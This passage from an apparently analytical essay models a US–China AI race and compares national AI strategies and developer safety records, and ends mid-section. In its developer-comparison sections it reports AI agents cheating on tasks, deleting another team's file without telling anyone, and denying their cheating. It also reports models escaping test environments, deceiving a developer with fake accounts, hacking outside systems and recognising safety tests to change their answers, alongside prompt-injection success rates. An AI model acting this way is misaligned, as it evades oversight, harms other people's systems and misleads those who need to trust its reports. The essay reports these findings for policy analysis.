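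The 15% figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite a median estimate of about 5% for extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. They chose a higher figure to include catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. By the essay's formula, a 5% risk would require a catastrophe 19 times as bad as winning is good, and a 30% risk would require one 2.3 times as bad.

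### Rivals that can watch and respond

States can change their choices over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a fixed rate g, while AI capability can grow at any rate up to a maximum of 1, which is higher than g. Danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge.

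A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The firms' behaviour depends on the hazard, which here means a constant rate of disaster equivalent to the danger of racing forever:

- Low hazard, below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race, and permanent pacing isn't stable.
- Middling hazard: racing and pacing are both stable.
- High hazard, above (1 − g)α: pacing is stable and perpetual racing isn't.

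With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both because it narrows the difference in growth between racing and pacing. The middle range widens as β increases, so the more rivals harm each other by advancing, the more depends on what each expects the other to do.

When the hazard is high, the leading state has reason to slow down even if its rival never would. The danger comes from the most capable AI, so if the leader advances only as fast as safety does, there is a safe period until the rival catches up.

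In the pacing strategy, however, the leader has to give up its lead. The follower races until it draws level, and then both advance together. The United States would therefore have to accept a tie with China, whereas Parrack, in arguing for pacing, assumes that the United States would stay ahead. And if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever even when the hazard is high, because it would otherwise have to wait a long time while dangerous systems already exist.

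Hidden progress makes pacing harder when the hazard is moderate. If rivals see each other's new models only when they come into use, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. Pacing then survives only if rivals notice the speed-up soon enough. When the hazard is low, pacing fails even with full openness, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't restart once they stop, and add each firm's uncertainty about whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If neither firm has much trust that the other is rational, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. With high trust, rational firms are very unlikely to race endlessly. Openness can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped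 is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. If detection is faster still, this temptation disappears.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but do not show, that their results might apply to the United States and China. But in their models, a disaster permanently ends both sides' profits. A state that expected to keep much of its economy after a disaster would have less reason to slow down.

### Which game governments are in

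Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rival states depends as much on the value of winning as on the size of the danger. If a cyberattack or pandemic would harm a state only half as much as winning would benefit it, the threshold in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is 67%. Almost any realistic risk is lower than that, which leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma. The restraint therefore comes mainly from the risk of extinction or something close to it. Even then, one reader of the essay objected that success might let leaders live almost indefinitely. A leader who valued that as highly as avoiding extinction would pause only if the risk was above 50%.

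Governments act on the risk they perceive. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have each put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk isn't zero. The essay also cites a poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried too, and point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to the safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government fears catastrophe more than it values winning.

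The two governments also need similar estimates of the risk. Suppose Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, and both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. Beijing will build regardless of what Washington does. If Washington knows this and thinks a second project adds no danger, it will build too, so the less worried government determines the outcome. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each government must be worried and know that the other is too. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but according to the essay, it is hard to know what to make of that.

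Each side would also need to see what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, although they accept that more efficient training could change this. Tan expects visibility to help while both countries are far from AGI, because a leader that can see it has time will spend that time on safety. Close to AGI, the same visibility could make countries rush, since one that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first.

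## The belief that domestic developers will build safer AI

A government may accept that fast AI development is dangerous and still choose it, because it thinks a rival's AI would be more dangerous. If it is right, its haste also protects other countries, and its national optimum may be close to the global one. The argument has three premises:

1. If the home country slows down, a rival will build the most powerful AI anyway.
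2. The home country's developers are less likely than the rival's to cause a catastrophe.
3. Hurrying doesn't make the home developers so careless that they lose this advantage.

People who call domestic AI "safer" may mean that it is less likely to escape human control, or that the people controlling it would use it better. An AI that escaped control would endanger Brazilians too, so they should also want the more careful developer to finish first. They may care much less whether Washington or Beijing controls an AI that works as intended.

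### When finishing first reduces the risk

Suppose the home developer's AI has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 20% risk, and only the first AI to be finished matters. If the home developer finishes first 60% of the time, the total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

Now the home developer hurries. It finishes first 80% of the time, but its own risk rises to 15%, so the total becomes

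0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 16%.

The home developer is still safer than its rival and now wins more often, yet a catastrophe has become more likely.

Let f be the home developer's chance of finishing first, h its risk and r the rival's risk, and let f′ and h′ be the home developer's figures after it hurries. Hurrying reduces the total risk if

f′(r − h′) > f(r − h).

Hurrying lowers the total risk only if it raises the product of the home developer's chance of finishing first and its safety advantage over the rival. In the example, hurrying raises the chance by a third but halves the advantage, from 10 points to 5, so the product falls. Hurrying would lower the total risk if the home developer's risk stayed below 12.5%, or if the rival were much more dangerous. With a rival risk of 40%, hurrying cuts the total from 22% to 20%.

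| Case | Home finishes first | Home risk | Rival risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home keeps its pace | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Home hurries | 80% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Home hurries at little cost to safety | 80% | 11% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Home and rival both hurry | 60% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Home slows down | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

If the slower developer also finishes and its AI is just as dangerous as before, the order in which they finish no longer affects the total risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is 28% when the home developer keeps its pace and 32% when it hurries. Finishing first then lowers the risk only if the winner stops the rival's project or makes it safer.

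Two rival developers may each believe they are the more careful one. Suppose they are equally fast, and each puts the risk from its own AI at 10% and from its rival's at 20%. Each thinks the total risk is 15%, and that it could reduce this to 14.4% by hurrying, which would raise its own risk to 12% but give it a 70% chance of winning. If the true risk is 15% for both and each adds two points by hurrying, the total rises to 17% and neither is more likely to win.

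### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner made a well-known version of the argument in his 2024 case for racing. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead and use the time to make AI follow human intentions. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the example, a home developer with an 80% chance of finishing first might slow down enough to cut its own risk to 5%, while its chance of finishing first fell to 70%. The total risk would be 9.5%, lower than in any row of the table.

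But this works only if the leader slows down in time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. They also object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead.

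*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, Lawfare, 2026) reports that the leading American laboratories said for years that they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. Amodei and Hassabis made the point together at the World Economic Forum. In June 2026, Amodei reversed Anthropic's position and endorsed binding tests before release, with a government power to block unsafe models. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That argument is about who controls AI, and it would apply even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

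Concern about who controls AI can justify haste that makes a catastrophe more likely. Count a catastrophe as 0 and a safe American success as 1, and suppose an American official values a safe Chinese success at 0.5. In the original example, hurrying raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.76, even though it raises the risk of catastrophe from 14% to 16%. The official would want to hurry at any value for a Chinese success below 0.875. A Brazilian who agreed with the official about every risk but valued a Chinese success at 0.95 would want the United States to keep its pace.

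Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues think this fear is reasonable. But Katzke and Futerman warned that an American monopoly could also end democracy in the United States. If so, an American success is worth less than 1, and the case for hurrying is weaker.

### A Chinese version of the argument

A Chinese official could make the same argument for Chinese developers. American companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the companies often took weeks to notice. The US federal government's pre-release review of new models is formally voluntary, whereas China requires a security assessment before any public release.

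There is less public evidence of this belief in China than in the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence for lasting dominance. His conclusion concerns China's ambitions and does not show how dangerous Chinese officials think American AI is.

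Chinese companies have made a different claim for their models, that nobody can cut customers off from them. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised "borderless access" the day after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. That claim does not address whether the model was less likely to cause harm.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory treat loss of control as a problem for frontier AI in general. Their report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines how agents might copy themselves or change in harmful ways as they expand their own memory and tools, and it proposes countermeasures. The report shows that concern about loss of control isn't confined to American laboratories, though it doesn't show how carefully Chinese companies work.

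### How American and Chinese developers compare

The leading American developers do better at making their models refuse dangerous requests. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to ZURB. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's safeguards as weaker than those of American models on biology, but possibly sturdier than those of other Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove its refusals anyway.

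These tests measure how easily people could misuse a model. The risk of a model escaping control depends more on what it does when nobody asks for anything harmful. One sign of this risk is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly.

In December 2026, the American start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

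| Models | Country | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | United States | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | United States | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models, including ones from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia | China and United States | 16.6–44.1% |
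| xAI's Grok 4.7 | United States | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, names Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers with the worst results, but the two lowest-ranked models are American. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The Chinese models' rates therefore lie between 16.6% and 44.1%.

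These differences don't follow national borders closely. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so Chinese developers might catch up within a model generation or two. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Training methods may matter more than a developer's nationality. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found rates of reward hacking from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates varied sharply with how developers trained the models after the initial stage. DeepSeek built R1-Zero as an experiment in relying on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, so its result isn't typical of Chinese models.

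Other tests of cheating give less reason to trust American models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five American models on hacking tasks. They cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cases, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute calls these rates lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. When CAISI examined 40 hacking challenges, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the answer online three times and o3 once. It found no such cases for models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but four cases are too few to support a ranking.

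Chinese models look weaker at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports a 64.7% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Google's best model. But the worst result, 94.3%, was for a model from Nvidia, an American company.

Actual incidents are even harder to compare. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment built by the British government, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had caused similar breaches. Semafor reported that during a British test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to persuade a human developer to add it to a project, and then told people the code was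 an innocent mistake. Most of the known cases involve American models, but that may be partly because American developers have looked for them, and companies that don't look have nothing to disclose.

Less capable models may also cause fewer serious incidents because they can do less. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A careless developer with a weak model could be less dangerous today than a careful one with a strong model, but become more dangerous when its models catch up.

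Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes experiments by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the scenario and adjusted its answers in 60% of cases, and GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Low cheating rates may partly reflect models that recognise a test.

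### Safety practices and who wins at home

A few American companies also have better safety practices than other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that five American and three Chinese developers carry out. Anthropic, for example, tested the same version of its model that it released, but didn't test for chemical risks. The institute's overall grades that winter were C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, and D or D− for Meta, xAI and all three Chinese developers.

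*10 key insights*, a summary of a project that monitors frontier AI risks, found a similar pattern. The GPT and Claude families had low risk scores throughout the year it covered. The scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, which suggests that some Chinese developers were improving.

Two Chinese companies have since limited their own models. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a move that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank, but noted that outsiders could not check the numbers until the company published the weights. Z.ai delayed publishing the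 weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and also tried to prevent reward hacking in training. American developers tend to keep dangerous skills in their models and restrict who can use them, which preserves the skills for defenders. A developer that publishes its weights has to remove the skills beforehand.

The evidence supports a claim about OpenAI and Anthropic better than one about American developers in general. A policy that speeds up every American developer doesn't necessarily help the most careful ones. Suppose the home country's 10% risk is the average for a careful developer, with a 5% risk and two thirds of home wins, and a careless one, with a 20% risk and the other third. If a faster race increases the careless developer's share of home wins to half, the average risk rises to 12.5%. That cancels the whole benefit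 of raising the home country's chance of finishing first from 60% to 80%, even though neither developer has become less careful.

None of these comparisons measures the risk in the example. A model that cheats in 4% of runs isn't ten times less likely to cause a global catastrophe than one that cheats in 40%. The tests give some reason to think h is lower than r if OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but they don't show how much lower, or how much of the difference would remain in a faster race.

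### Whether China is racing without restraint

The premise that a rival will build anyway has become more plausible as Chinese models have improved. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of American chip controls failed to open a lasting gap. But the premise holds only if China would reach dangerous capabilities soon even if the United States slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and chips, American restraint would slow them too.

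Graylin and Rosenwasser also reject the idea that China won't regulate AI. Every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine or suspend companies. In the United States, federal review before release was voluntary and covered cyber risks, although states such as California had passed their own laws. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China had already reciprocated, if that was what American caution depended on.

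China's rules show that a government can require approval before release without stopping its AI industry. But a review that enforces content controls may do little to detect a model that could escape human control. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Their other evidence is that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed limited exports, even though the H200 was better than domestic chips. A government that put building the strongest possible model above everything else would have let its laboratories buy them. But a government preparing for a long contest might accept weaker chips now so that the United States couldn't cut off its supply later. The decision is therefore good evidence against an all-out sprint, but weaker evidence against a longer race.

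Rendall and colleagues add that the two countries haven't adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think some people who warn of a race with China are sincere, while others may be exaggerating deliberately. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit from policies that favour speed. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

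Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. In the example, an American policy that raised the home risk to 15% and provoked China into hurrying too would increase the total risk from 14% to 19%. The United States would still have only a 60% chance of finishing first.

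## What official national strategies say about advantage and catastrophe

Governments publish strategies that set out what they want from AI and what they fear. If a host country follows its national optimum, we would expect its strategy to put advantage first, focus on dangers to its own citizens, and do little to slow AI development. Four questions help compare documents with different purposes: which goal comes first, whether the text mentions catastrophe or loss of control, whether harm to foreigners counts, and what binding rules and funding follow.

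### American plans, orders and promises

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also promises a new age of prosperity and security, specifically for the American people.

The plan warns that frontier systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it tells federal agencies to test for this. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of these systems are poorly understood and recommends research on how to interpret and control them, but its stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan never describes AI escaping human control, and it sets no budget for the research.

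The 2025 US AI Action Plan presents foreigners mostly as customers for American AI or as rivals who shouldn't get advanced chips. Biosecurity is an exception, because the plan calls for allies to screen orders for synthetic DNA too. At home, it would make screening compulsory for institutions that receive federal research money, so one of its firmest safety rules applies to buyers of DNA and not to AI developers. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government.

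The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026, concentrates on hacking. It sets up a voluntary framework for new models, in which the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. A model that was dangerous only because of its abilities in biology or its tendency to resist control would fall outside the framework.

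The order rules out mandatory licensing and relies on existing funds. Its intended beneficiaries include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it doesn't mention victims abroad. Earlier drafts set 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) reports that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft to avoid hindering American leadership in AI.

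Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it set up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. Within two weeks, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Axios' *AI+ Government* said this effectively created a licensing regime. Outsiders could not easily judge the framework, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it so that Congress could use it in writing legislation.

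The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
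2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, and Gan adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The accord acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense.

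Unlike the June framework, the accord applies while companies are still training a model. OpenAI's agents broke into German and Australian systems during testing, so controls at that stage could protect foreigners as much as Americans. But the companies enforce the controls themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

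The president's statements changed repeatedly that autumn. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On October 4, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, he told Reuters that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. That condition is a clear example of positional thinking, since it makes the acceptable amount of safety depend on a rival's progress. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

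The clearest binding rules on American frontier developers come from the states. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, says that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and that New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. But in March 2026 the federal government asked Congress to override state rules that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026).

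### China's different audiences

China released its non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It presents AI as an international public good and calls for help for developing countries and cooperation through the United Nations. On safety, it calls for shared risk assessments, tests and emergency responses, mostly in general terms.

Comparing this document directly with the American plan would be too favorable to China, because Beijing wrote it for foreign governments. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, is a better match. The Communist Party's recommendations for that plan also put national strength first. They called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. They also called for better AI laws and ethical rules, and listed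 AI with nuclear technology, biology and space as fields in which China must strengthen its national security.

The most explicit Chinese text on loss of control comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its 2024 safety framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is nonbinding guidance. China's binding rule requires a security assessment before release and covers services offered to the public.

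China's support for international governance also has limits. Chatham House judges that Beijing can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House also thinks Washington has no incentive to accept international limits, because it can regulate American companies itself.

### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Union has the strongest binding rules of the governments compared here, and it has few frontier developers to lose. Its AI Act aims to improve the single market and encourage trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and basic rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers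 to effects on the EU market, so any protection for people elsewhere is a side effect.

The EU also wants a larger AI industry. In 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, whereas Chatham House puts funding to implement and enforce the AI Act at €1 billion. France and Germany, home to the developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for weaker rules on the underlying models. As the theory predicts, governments with a national developer to protect wanted less caution.

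Britain's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country "a global AI superpower", but it also took seriously the long-term risk, to Britain and the world, of AI that doesn't share human aims. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain arranged in 2023, mentioned "catastrophic" harm and described many AI risks as inherently international. Binding rules have been slower to follow. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development but hadn't yet done so. According to Chatham House, Britain initially gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than a major laboratory spends in a week.

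South Korea builds no frontier models, but its AI law imposes safety duties on systems trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations. The law also promotes the domestic AI industry, and its maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). Because South Korea supplies memory for AI chips, it has more to gain from fast AI development than most countries without a frontier developer.

In the speed model, countries that get few of the gains and much of the harm want a slower pace than the global optimum, but they mostly don't ask for one in their strategies. Chatham House finds that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation, and that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear being cut off. This is consistent with the model, because these countries can't set the pace, and a government that can only influence how well its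 country uses AI will write mostly about that.

### Where American and Chinese texts agree

The GCSP essay identifies four dangers that appear in policy documents from very different governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. The EU's code of practice lists almost the same dangers. A draft bill in the US Congress and the framework from China's TC260 both use training compute to identify the most powerful systems, and both countries have some form of testing before release and reporting of serious incidents.

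The agreement is strongest on weapons and hacking. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The overlap on manipulation is smaller than the essay suggests, because the American plan requires officials to remove references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. The essay calls loss of control the most debated item. The White House accord covers alignment and unintended hacking, but TC260 goes further and describes an AI that tries to take power.

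The essay also counts a framework from G42, a company, as the position of the United Arab Emirates, and one from Shanghai AI Laboratory as part of China's position. These frameworks are weak evidence of the governments' own views.

The two governments also agree most easily on measures that require them to give up the least. Keeping AI away from terrorists doesn't weaken either side's position relative to the other, but a limit on dangerous training runs might. A shared list of risks therefore shows that each government could explain its fears to the other, but not that either would give up any of its lead.

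### What a strategy can reveal

Official texts show what a government is willing to tell a particular audience and what it has told its agencies to do, but they are weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice. Britain's promise of a law on frontier AI, which it didn't deliver on time, overstated how far the government would intervene. The American order understated this by rejecting licensing shortly before the government blocked two models. It is also hard to interpret a text that doesn't mention a danger, because officials may have left it out to avoid alarming investors or because the assessment is secret.

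In *The State's Role in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) coded 31 national strategies and found thirteen functions that governments gave themselves, such as education, research funding, ethics and national security, which they grouped into development, control and promotion. Every strategy contained all three, but East Asian and post-Soviet countries emphasised development, EU members emphasised control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland emphasised promotion by the private sector. Preventing catastrophe was not one of the thirteen functions. But most of these strategies predate ChatGPT, so they show how governments thought before frontier AI became a prominent concern.

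A company's prospectus can be franker about risk than a government's national strategy, because investors can sue a company that hides a risk and governments face no such threat over what their strategies omit. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Neglect, doubt or futility

American and Chinese strategies fit the theory fairly well. Both put national strength first, and neither government limits the pace of AI development for the sake of people abroad. But officials who cared about everyone equally might write similar documents if they doubted the danger. Chatham House says that AI is still a peripheral concern for decision-makers and that the costs of failing to govern it are poorly understood. Trump's "hoax" remark, if sincere, also suggests doubt.

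Officials might instead accept that the danger is real but think that regulation at the frontier can't reduce it. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes this argument. He supports rules on how people use AI but sees three obstacles to limiting its development worldwide.

The first is verification. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but DNA suppliers can flag dangerous orders. Koonin thinks AI leaves no comparable evidence, since training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks like forecasting the weather. That is a fair point about smaller models, but the newest frontier models need enormous data centres, and a few companies own most of the chips.

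Koonin's second obstacle is self-interest. Countries have repeatedly missed their climate targets because the costs of cutting emissions are immediate and local, while the benefits are distant and shared with free riders. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to break an agreement is stronger. Koonin argues that democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret. This obstacle is the same gap between national and global interests that the theory describes, and Koonin doesn't expect it to close.

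The last obstacle is AI's usefulness. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but slower AI could mean later cancer treatments and lower harvests. Doctors, farmers and software developers would therefore all oppose a long restraint. But if those gains reach people everywhere, they raise the optimal pace of AI development for the world as well as for individual countries.

Koonin concludes that the United States should stay at the frontier, strengthen its defences and pursue only narrow agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. In another Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson instead calls for a rapid détente with China built on AI arms control.

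### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Different explanations can lead to the same chosen speed, so a government's choice isn't enough to tell which one is right. In the speed model, a host government chooses 0.83 if its country gets half of the gains and bears a tenth of the harm. A government that counts everyone equally but thinks the danger is only a fifth as large also chooses 100/(100 + 20), or 0.83. A government that accepts the full danger makes the same choice if it thinks only a fifth of that danger depends on its own speed, because rivals will go ahead anyway.

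They would respond differently to new information:

| Reason for choosing 0.83 | After proof that the full danger is real | After learning that half of the harm would fall at home | After rivals reliably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own gains and losses | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Doubts the danger | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Thinks restraint is futile | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Real governments probably combine all three reasons, and the table leaves out any strategic prize, but it still shows what to look for. The break-ins of 2026 were new evidence of danger, and American policy changed in response. The 2025 plan did not mention AI escaping control, while the accord 14 months later asked companies to stop their models from hacking. Doubt about the danger therefore explains some of the earlier silence. However, the response placed little burden on the companies and did not restrict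 their pace.

American texts go into the most detail on cyberattacks, where the United States would probably bear a much larger share of the harm than in a pandemic. This focus could reflect a government that mainly considers harm at home, or one that was skeptical of AI risks and started with hacking because it was the best-documented danger by 2026. A clearer test would be how much Washington did after equally strong evidence that AI could help someone start a pandemic.

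No rival has reliably stopped, so nobody has tested the last column. But futility can't fully explain American policy, because the federal government does less than Koonin recommends. Koonin would require laboratories to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body that could demand changes, and would prioritize public funding for interpretability research. These measures would work at home whatever China did. The accord instead leaves the checking to company boards and the auditors they hire.

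California's law fits poorly with a purely economic version of the theory. The state is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but has only about 0.5% of the world's people, so it probably has more to gain from AI, relative to the deaths it would suffer in a global catastrophe, than the United States as a whole. Yet California adopted binding rules that mention loss of control, and the federal government didn't. One likely reason is that California has no army and no rivalry with China. Its law also requires reports rather than slower development, so the state gives up little.

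Measures that put almost no burden on the host country and mainly help foreigners would give the clearest evidence. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened. A duty to search for such incidents and report them quickly to the affected government wouldn't slow American research or depend on Chinese cooperation. A government that took the danger seriously and cared about foreigners would have little reason to refuse this duty, even if it thought limits on frontier development were futile. Neither the June order nor the accord's four layers include such a duty.

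## Sharing safety technology with rivals

A host country that won't slow its own developers can still reduce the danger by making a rival's AI safer. If an accident in China would also harm Americans, the United States gains from preventing it, even while the two countries compete. The size of that gain depends on how far the harm would spread, so Washington would have little selfish reason to help prevent an accident that damaged only Chinese companies.

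### When helping a rival pays

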